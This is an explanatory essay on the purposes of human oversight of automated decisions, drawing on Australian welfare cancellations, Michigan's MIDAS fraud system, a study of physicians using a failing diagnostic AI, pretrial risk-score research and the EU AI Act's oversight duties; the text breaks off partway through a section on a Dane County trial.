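# What human oversight of automated decisions is for: error correction, justification, dignity, individual judgment, accountability and authorship

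## What a human overseer can be for

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person a part in decisions that a computer system makes or prepares, such as whether to stop a welfare payment or release a prisoner. The system may be an artificial intelligence (AI) model or a program that applies fixed rules. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits, in its Article 22, when organisations may leave important decisions entirely to software, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. AI developers also often promise a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. What the person is supposed to contribute is usually left unspecified, and *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of such promises, argues that too few people have examined the question.

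In Australia, job seekers who receive an unemployment benefit must search for work, attend appointments and meet other conditions. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated computer system counts their failures to do so. After repeated failures a job seeker enters a Penalty Zone, and a third failure in that zone leads to cancellation of the payment. At that stage an officer of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment immediately, and the job seeker went without it for at least four weeks.

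Until April 2022 this matched the statute, which said the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. That person might have no excuse, but cancelling the payment might still be the wrong response. Nobody changed the software, though, and the officers carried on as before. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully before the department in charge paused these cancellations in July 2024.

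The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) proposed to fix the process by adding people. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) promised "human decision-makers as a key part of the decision-making process". *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that the department announced in October 2026 that cancellations would return on 26 October. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". The old process already had a person in it, so adding people doesn't settle what a person should do for the job seeker who turned up in the afternoon.

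The person could check the facts. The outsourced employment provider that reported the missed appointment may have made a mistake, and catching it takes somebody who knows the rules, can see the provider's records and can change the result. This was hard to do well, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), described the background records available to officers as minimal and generic. The person could instead explain the cancellation, which the agency's letters did badly. This requires understanding how the decision was made, but not the power to change it. Or the person could listen to whoever is about to lose the payment, which has to happen before the payment stops. Listening takes longer, but it can reveal information that isn't in any file. Between July and September 2024, newly disclosed information was the reason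 for 61% of Services Australia's findings that a person was not capable of meeting the requirements.

In 2022, Parliament added the question of whether cancellation is the right response at all. An officer who decides this needs the authority to leave a proven failure unpunished, and must know about circumstances such as a risk of homelessness or violence at home. Someone may also have to answer for the decision afterwards, and for that it matters more that the person is named and holds an official position than that they are skilled at reviewing files.

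Who should oversee decisions depends on which of these jobs they are doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. The hours needed vary even more. The Antipoverty Centre says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in one year before the pause. Checking each file for two minutes would take about 2,700 hours a year, while talking with each person for an hour would take 80,000.

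Power and time are also not enough if the person is looking for the wrong thing. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who lost his benefit for missing a deadline that nobody had told him about, although the benefits office had his medical certificate. He asked for an internal review in August 2025. Almost eight months later, a review officer upheld the decision as a refusal of his claim, when the office had actually cancelled his benefit.

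### Nine roles

*Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), gives the fullest list of roles a human overseer might have. It lists nine, as illustrations rather than a complete set.

A human overseer can have three corrective roles. Error correction means fixing outputs that are factually wrong. Situational correction means changing an output that is sound for most cases but not for this one. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, while the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. Bias correction deals with outputs that may fit the training data but still reflect a systemic bias that society rejects. An overseer can also have a resilience role, which is to take over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot sends the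 plane into a nosedive.

In a justificatory role, the overseer gives reasons for a decision so that the person who receives it can accept or contest it. A dignitary role protects the people affected from being treated as mere objects. On the strong argument, the overseer's humanity alone provides this protection, while on the weak argument it comes from what the overseer does for them. Accountability roles provide someone for the law to hold liable or the public to blame. One such role is the "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome they had no power to change.

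People admit to the remaining four roles less often. A stand-in shows that somebody has done something about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve only this purpose. A person in a friction role slows the process down. Regulators could, for example, slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job. Keeping human truckers at the wheel protects their livelihood, though it could also cause more accidents. A person in an interface role links the system to its users, as a tax adviser does when entering a client's details into a program and explaining the result.

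One person often fills several of these roles at once, and some have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator might therefore want a human involved even if that makes the system perform worse.

Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a human overseer has succeeded unless somebody states the overseer's role. Each role requires different powers. An error corrector must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge only has to be present and needs no power at all. A regulator who has not chosen among these roles cannot equip the person, pick a measure of success, or learn from failure. Leaving the role unstated also hides motives. Professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors, but if that were really the aim, lawmakers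 could consider demanding better algorithms instead. Where regulators are reluctant to choose a role themselves, Crootof and colleagues would have them make designers state one, rewarding a well-defended answer with lighter scrutiny and penalizing those who refuse.

The case of the Australian officers supports this. If their job was to decide whether job seekers had a reasonable excuse, they may have done it conscientiously in all 964 cases. The failure is visible only if their job was to decide whether a payment should stop. Parliament had changed the role, but no audit of the old role would have revealed that, and the agencies' quality checks did not.

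### Gates and switches

A second way to classify human involvement is by its causal role rather than its purpose. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find the usual terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" too vague. They ask instead whether the process would produce a decision without the person.

If an automated process would not by default produce its decision without a person, that person is a human in the loop, and their involvement is constitutive. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. If the process would by default produce its decision anyway, but the person can prevent, change or replace it, the person is a human on the loop and their involvement is corrective, like a switch. Two neighbouring steps on an older, influential scale of machine authority show the difference. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next,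 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. This is a small increase in machine authority on the scale, but it changes the person's involvement from constitutive to corrective.

Corrective involvement takes three forms, according to when the person acts:

- Synchronous: the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. Elapsed time is irrelevant, so a reviewer who goes through a day's decisions before their release still counts.
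- Asynchronous: the person reviews decisions after they have taken effect, through logs or audits, and can only improve later ones.
- Anticipatory: the person sets limits in advance on what the system may decide, and can revise them in the light of how it behaves.

A self-driving car can involve all of these positions except the asynchronous one. It may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes (a gate) but choose its own route unless the driver objects (a synchronous switch). In an emergency, it may brake faster than anyone could react, using sensitivity settings that a person adjusted beforehand (anticipatory control). The same person can occupy more than one position, which creates further difficulties.

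Overseers can hold the same position in a process but serve different purposes. The Australian officer was a gate on this definition, since no cancellation followed until the officer recorded a failure. The decision-maker the department promised in 2025 would most likely be a gate too, but would have to answer a different question. One purpose can also be served from several positions. An approval step, a veto or a weekly audit may each reveal an error, although the audit comes too late for someone who has already gone four weeks without income. Some purposes do rule out certain positions. If the purpose is to have a human make the decision, a veto that nobody uses is hardly enough.

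Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They define a "human overseer" as a person on the loop who is ready and able to intervene to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that a well-prepared person with the power to intervene under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the perfunctory approval that could satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. This seems right where the aim is to reduce risk. But their definition builds in that aim, so it would exclude a person whose task is to give reasons or a hearing. In the wider sense, an overseer is anyone with a role in or over an automated decision process, whether they must approve each decision or can intervene, and whatever their job title.

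An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's output. The number of overrides is a poor measure of an overseer's worth, because a vigilant person who finds nothing wrong will have none. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny, also produces few overrides, and the two can look the same to an observer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 research in which flight crews followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Baum and Laux describe a subtler effect of long use, in which an intensive care clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has come from the warning system itself. The clinician can still override an alert, but has partly lost the independent view that would make an override useful.

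### From nine roles to six purposes

Some of the nine roles concern the decision and the people it affects, while others concern the overseer, the pace of the process or the organisation's image. Six purposes are enough to judge whether an overseer does anything for the people affected. Each purpose has its own test of meaningfulness, a condition the overseer's involvement must meet to serve that purpose.

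| Purpose | What the overseer contributes | Roles it takes in from Crootof and colleagues | Does its value depend on better outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Changes wrong outputs to right ones more often than right ones to wrong ones | Error and bias correction, most situational correction, resilience | Yes |
| Justification | Gives the affected person the reasons on which the decision rests | Justificatory | Partly |
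| Dignity | Hears and addresses the affected person, instead of only processing a file | Dignitary | Partly; on the strong argument, no |
| Individual judgment | Decides the case on its own merits, not as one of a class | The part of situational correction that concerns fairness | Partly |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision and can face sanctions | Accountability, without the liability sponge | Partly |
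| Authorship | Makes a collective decision in the name of the people it binds | None directly; the stand-in comes nearest | No |

The six tests exclude warm-body roles, because these serve the overseer's livelihood, and interface roles, because these serve the user's convenience. The tests also exclude friction, because slowness is a means, and whether it helps depends on what somebody does with the time. An overseer who meets none of the tests is a stand-in who merely shows that the organisation has done something.

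Individual judgment should be treated separately from error correction, because it can be needed even when the system has made no mistake. Crootof and colleagues class it as situational correction, but grant that it can be a matter of equity, meaning a departure from a general rule where applying the rule would defeat its purpose or be unjust. In the afternoon-appointment case, the system correctly found that the job seeker had missed the appointment without an excuse. Somebody still has to decide whether four weeks without income is a fitting response, and there is no set of correct answers to check that decision against. Mercy, which means treating a person more leniently than the rules or their conduct require, is even less a matter of accuracy. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide this kind of individual justice, which assesses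 each case without comparing it to earlier ones or generalising from them. If so, better software would not remove the need for a human overseer in such cases.

Authorship, the other addition, means that a person acting for the public actually made the decision. The three professors come close to this idea when their summary of the nine roles mentions people who "stand in for other humans and human values", but they go on to describe the stand-in mostly as a symbol. Under Australian social security law, the head of the department may have computer programs make decisions, which the law then treats as the head's own. This makes accountability possible, because the public has an official to hold responsible for each cancellation, but it doesn't show that any person acting for the public decided to cancel. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australian courts have not yet clearly settled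 whether an official must exercise every discretion personally.

*Humanwashing* cites a shorter list from Eggert, who finds three separate problems in the idea of "meaningful human control": compliance, dignity and responsibility. The last two correspond closely to dignity and accountability in the table, but Eggert's list has no separate entry for reasons, equity or the question of who decides in the public's name.

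### When the outcome would have been the same

If removing the overseer would not change any decision, the overseer contributed nothing to correcting errors, but may have contributed a good deal by explaining the decisions or hearing people out.

The Australian agencies and their Ombudsman faced this question in practice, because some of the 964 people would have lost their payments even if an officer had properly considered their circumstances. The department decided to compensate only those whose payments would have survived a lawful decision, and by 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach neither fair nor reasonable, partly because it left people to find old records to repair the agency's mistake. The Ombudsman also held that a cancellation without the required consideration remained unlawful even if consideration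 would have led to the same result. On this view, the lack of human judgment was a wrong in itself, whether or not it changed the outcome.

Most of the purposes are partly about improving decisions and partly about what people are owed regardless. Reasons help people contest mistakes, but a person who has lost an income may be owed reasons even when the decision was correct. Having to answer for a decision can make an official more careful, but people who have been wronged may want somebody to answer for it whether or not that improves the next decision. Individual judgment aims at a better result for the person concerned, but it may make decisions less consistent between cases or less often correct overall.

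If oversight is valuable only for its outcomes, a person has no special claim to the job. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to grant or refuse discounts on electricity bills. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts how Civio, a transparency organisation, showed that the program refused the discount to people who were entitled to it. Civio sought the program's code, and its *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reports that Spain's Supreme Court ordered the code's release. Outsiders who can read a program may well find such a fault sooner than a clerk who sees one refusal at a time.

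Human oversight can make outcomes worse even when its purpose doesn't depend on outcomes. Crootof and colleagues think that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges, the value of a human hearing the case and giving reasons might favour keeping judges central to sentencing. They also call sacrificing accuracy for dignity only "debatably worthwhile". There is a real case against it, because the extra mistakes affect particular people.

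As a system becomes more accurate, human review has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. If a system gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions fixes 100 and spoils 40. If the system gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 49. The actual result may be worse, since people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them. Showing the reviewer only the doubtful cases would help for a while. But once a system is more accurate than its reviewers on every kind of case, requiring their review for the sake of accuracy makes decisions less accurate, and the case for a human has to rest on one of the five purposes other than error correction.

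## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: catching the machine's errors

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a far less accurate program. On 1 October 2013 it switched on MIDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud by people who had claimed benefits, decide their cases and collect the penalties. The fullest account of how MIDAS worked is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused.

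MIDAS first compared the wages employers reported with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits. The agency asked employers for weekly earnings, but if an employer gave only a quarterly total, MIDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. A person might earn $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lose the job and truthfully claim benefits for the other nine. The formula would put $200 of earnings in every week, so the weeks on benefits would look like fraud.

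After flagging a claimant, MIDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Claimants who had gone paperless received it in an account on the agency's website, along with a generic email that did not mention fraud. MIDAS went back through six years of claims, so some of these people had stopped receiving benefits long before. As Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) points out, they may have had no reason to check that account. Paper questionnaires went to the last address on file, even if earlier letters had come back undelivered. But not everyone was out of reach, since somebody opened one plaintiff's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud.

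People had 10 days to answer online, or 14 by post. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission. MIDAS could not establish intent, but it treated a failure to answer as proof of it. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" also received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied any intent to deceive. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits, a penalty of two to four times that sum, and interest of 1% a month. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency seized their tax refunds and, if those weren't enough, part of their wages. Two plaintiffs said they learned of the accusation only when the agency took a refund.

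Staff took part in many cases. An employee could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, and the case record showed either the employee's name or the word "batch". But employees who decided cases used the same logic trees (chains of if-then rules) as the program. One contractor had recommended automation because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which staff saw as too punitive. In one plaintiff's case, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers and opened the file, and the case record listed "batch" as closing it about four hours later. An employee later swore that she had decided the case herself.

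### What the reviews found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to re-examine the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure about MIDAS, which is that a first, partial review had found the system wrong 93% of the time. The complete review found lower rates. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had resolved, and 44% of the 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

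These rates come from different sets of cases, so they can't show that investigators roughly halved the errors. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the ones they handled may have been easier or harder from the start. The reviewers' rules also affected the rates. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, and federal monitors had found that unreturned questionnaires accounted for most of the automated findings of intentional misrepresentation they examined. A group with many such cases would have a high reversal rate whatever an investigator might have concluded about them.

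The reversal rate also doesn't measure how many errors investigators prevented, because the review covered only people whom the agency had penalised. It left out flagged claimants whom investigators had cleared. For example, one investigator might receive 100 flagged claimants, 86 of them innocent, clear 75 of the innocent, and penalise the other 25 people, 11 of them wrongly. Another might receive 100 flagged claimants, 44 of them innocent, and penalise them all without reading anything. Both would have a reversal rate of 44%, although the first prevented 75 errors and the second prevented none.

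It is not even clear which cases belong in which group. By the agency's count, the computer resolved 64% of the reviewed cases, but it also estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings came from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called auto-adjudication. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. To measure what investigators contributed, the agency would have had to send them a random share of the flagged cases, leave the rest to the program, and check the results in both groups, including the people who were cleared.

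The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for reversals, as of May 2017, in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversed cases, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. Even a careful investigator who followed agency practice and worked from the file would have missed nearly all of these errors. Catching them required weekly wage records, a conversation with the claimant, or the authority to reject the averaging formula.

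### Requiring a person

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, over its automated findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the agreement codified practices adopted since August 2015, when the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

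Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, as if the person's strengths would add to the machine's. The Michigan settlement partly avoided this by also requiring the agency to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, and delay collection during appeals. Those terms gave reviewers some of the information they had lacked, but staff may not have used it. According to the complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), an earlier ruling in the five plaintiffs' case, the staff involved after August 2015 exercised no more discretion than the program had.

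Claims for damages took longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), allowed claimants to seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the court voted 4–3 and had never before held that such damages were available. That October, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, open only to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

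The *Cahoo* plaintiffs had less success. In 2020 the district court found strong evidence that MIDAS's procedures denied people basic due process, but refused to let the five plaintiffs sue on behalf of about 67,000 others, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). It reasoned that no clearly established law made the forms and appeal procedures inadequate for people whose benefits had already ended. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

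### When review reduces errors

To pass the test for error correction, a reviewer must fix more outputs than they spoil. Whether they do depends on three rates:

- *e*, the system's error rate: the share of its outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides
- *f*, the false override rate: the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides

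After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed plus the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled:

errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review removes e·d errors and adds (1 − e)·f. It therefore helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

If a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 4% of right ones, review reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. When the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer misses errors in 8% of all cases and adds errors in 3.2%, so the total falls from 20% to 11.2%. When the system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer misses errors in 2% of cases and adds them in 3.8%, so the total rises from 5% to 5.8%. The break-even error rate is e = f/(d + f), where d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches and f is the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides.

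The formula assumes a decision with only two possible results, such as fraud or no fraud, so overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. A reviewer who must set the amount a claimant owes may replace one wrong figure with another. If the reviewer above got the new figure right only half the time, review would reduce a system error rate of 20% only to 17.2%.

It also counts all errors equally. In Michigan, a false finding of fraud could cost someone five times the disputed benefits in repayment and penalties, while a missed fraud cost the state only the benefits. An agency might reasonably want a reviewer who prevents false accusations even if total errors increase. In that case, it should measure the two kinds of error separately.

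MIDAS was wrong so often that almost any informed review would have reduced its errors. If 85% of its automated findings were wrong, an investigator who mistakenly cleared half of the real frauds would still have reduced errors by catching just 9% of the false findings. Clearing everyone would have been right 85% of the time. This assumes the later reviewers' reversals were correct, which is generous for the cases they overturned merely because nobody had responded. Still, at any plausible error rate for MIDAS, a person with access to the facts would probably not have made things worse.

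### Physicians and a failing AI

A reviewer's detection rate and false override rate vary with the task, the reviewer's confidence and what the reviewer believes about the machine. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when a system that people have reason to trust begins to fail, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026).

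Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

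In the first block, the participants were right about 81% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so their involvement nearly doubled the errors. By the formula, they must have overridden about 10% of the AI's correct recommendations if they caught none of its mistakes, and about 21% if they caught them all. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same tendency in other studies, in which physicians frequently dismissed accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

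From the second block on, the participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly, and so detected the error, 58% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the worked example, but only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two answers. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

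One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Half of the participants did this and could then revise their answer. It did not improve their performance overall, and in the last block they were right only 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Their initial answers in that block were about as accurate as in the others, but they gave up some of the correct ones when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI.

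This doesn't prove that deciding first is harmful. Each group had only 24 people, and the difference appeared in a block with mismatched sounds and pictures. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that points the other way, in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Still, the first experiment is a good reason to test the technique before assuming it works. In that experiment's artificial setting, the system collapsed faster than most real ones would. Participants had no patient to examine and no pressure from a full waiting room, which would probably have made the task harder. Field evidence, such as studies of judges who override risk scores, is needed to show what professionals do when the consequences are real.

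Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards of success. The person and the AI together should do either better than the AI alone or no worse than the person alone. The formula expresses the first standard. The second matters to anyone deciding whether to introduce the AI at all, and the participants did not meet it from the second block onward.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Neely (2026) recommends in *A human in the loop is not a control*. But a reviewer who overrides every decision would catch every planted error, so the organisation also needs to include decisions it knows to be correct and count how many the reviewer wrongly overrides.

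### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of a high-risk system to build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

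These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, which include deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, they might not cover a program like MIDAS, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

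Article 14 describes an overseer's abilities but sets no minimum for results. An overseer could have all of these abilities and still add more errors than they remove. Awareness of automation bias looks like an especially weak protection, because the physicians who had to form their own opinion first still abandoned correct answers.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more demanding way to judge oversight. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

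- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: a person overrides the wrong outputs and relies on the right ones, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

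Human oversight passes the test for error correction if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. Detecting errors is not enough, because the person may also override correct decisions and cancel the benefit. Synergy is a stricter standard, because it also requires doing better than the unaided person. In the later blocks of the heart-sound experiment, participants detected some errors and improved on the AI, so they passed the test, but they never achieved synergy.

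Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from "systemic oversight," in which people monitor results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a hurried physician to notice that an AI has begun to fail. Michigan's wage formula was a systemic fault. An investigator who noticed it in one file could have helped only that claimant unless an official with authority over the program stopped the formula's use.

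## Judges and pretrial risk scores: whether overrides improve decisions

In Michigan, reviewers could check a fraud finding by reopening the file and getting the wage records, but nobody can check most decisions to jail a person before trial that way. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person goes home or stays in custody until trial. Judges often do this indirectly by setting cash bail, a sum the person must deposit with the court to be released. The person has not been convicted, so the decision rests on what they might do in the coming months.

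Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released before trial. The score typically adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. A rule then converts the score into a recommendation, which the judge is free to override.

The court finds out whether a released defendant returns to court and commits no new crimes, but it can't find out what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A mistaken release may be in the news if the person commits a violent crime, but a mistaken detention stays hidden because a detained person who would have come to every hearing looks just like one who would have fled. The error-correction formula requires the share of recommendations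 that were wrong, which is unknown for the people in jail.

Studying only the people who were released can make a risk score look better than it is. Judges may have detained the low scorers who seemed most dangerous, so those they released would get into trouble less often than the whole low-scoring group would if everyone in it were released.

### Judges against the score in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem in a study of a large mid-Atlantic city. They studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The top score for a new arrest, which about 16% of defendants received, always led to a recommendation to detain. Judges usually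 decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Judges differ in strictness as well as skill, which makes their results hard to compare. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's misconduct rate with the rate from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because both release the same number of people, any difference must come from whom the judge released. A judge who is more lenient than the official recommendation but ranks defendants exactly as the score does would get the same misconduct rate as the score.

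To work out the alternative, the researchers had to estimate how all the low scorers would have behaved if released, including those whom judges had detained. The court's rota assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, and their cases nearly show what happens when all of those people are released. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

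On average, the overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random, although that figure is uncertain (standard error of 14 points). The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), reports the same 90%.

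Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, but the estimate extrapolates slightly beyond the data and is imprecise enough that the true figure could exceed 15.9%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have missed court or faced a new arrest. This seems hard to believe, because it would mean that the people the judges detained were safer, on average, than the people they released.

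The 90% result is more robust. It was at least 87% when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the result can't be explained simply by judges concentrating on the most serious crimes.

Most traits a court might look for in an overseer did not predict which judges did better. Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation and past work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference, and the better judges overrode the score about as often as the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The better and weaker judges used the facts behind the score in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on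 people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

The weaker judges also reacted more to bad news about other defendants. When the police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while that person was awaiting trial at home, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the arrest gave them almost no information about the people now in front of them. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

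The "better" group is defined loosely because estimates for individual judges are noisy. It includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the score. Still, judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, which suggests that the differences between judges were not just luck. A court that wants good overseers would have to measure their results, because it could learn very little from their credentials.

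### The Dane County trial

The judges in that city all had the score, so the study could not show whether they would have done better or worse without it. Researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to answer that question. The first paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020), described it as the first field experiment of this kind.

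From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The PSA uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a "signature bond", release without a deposit.

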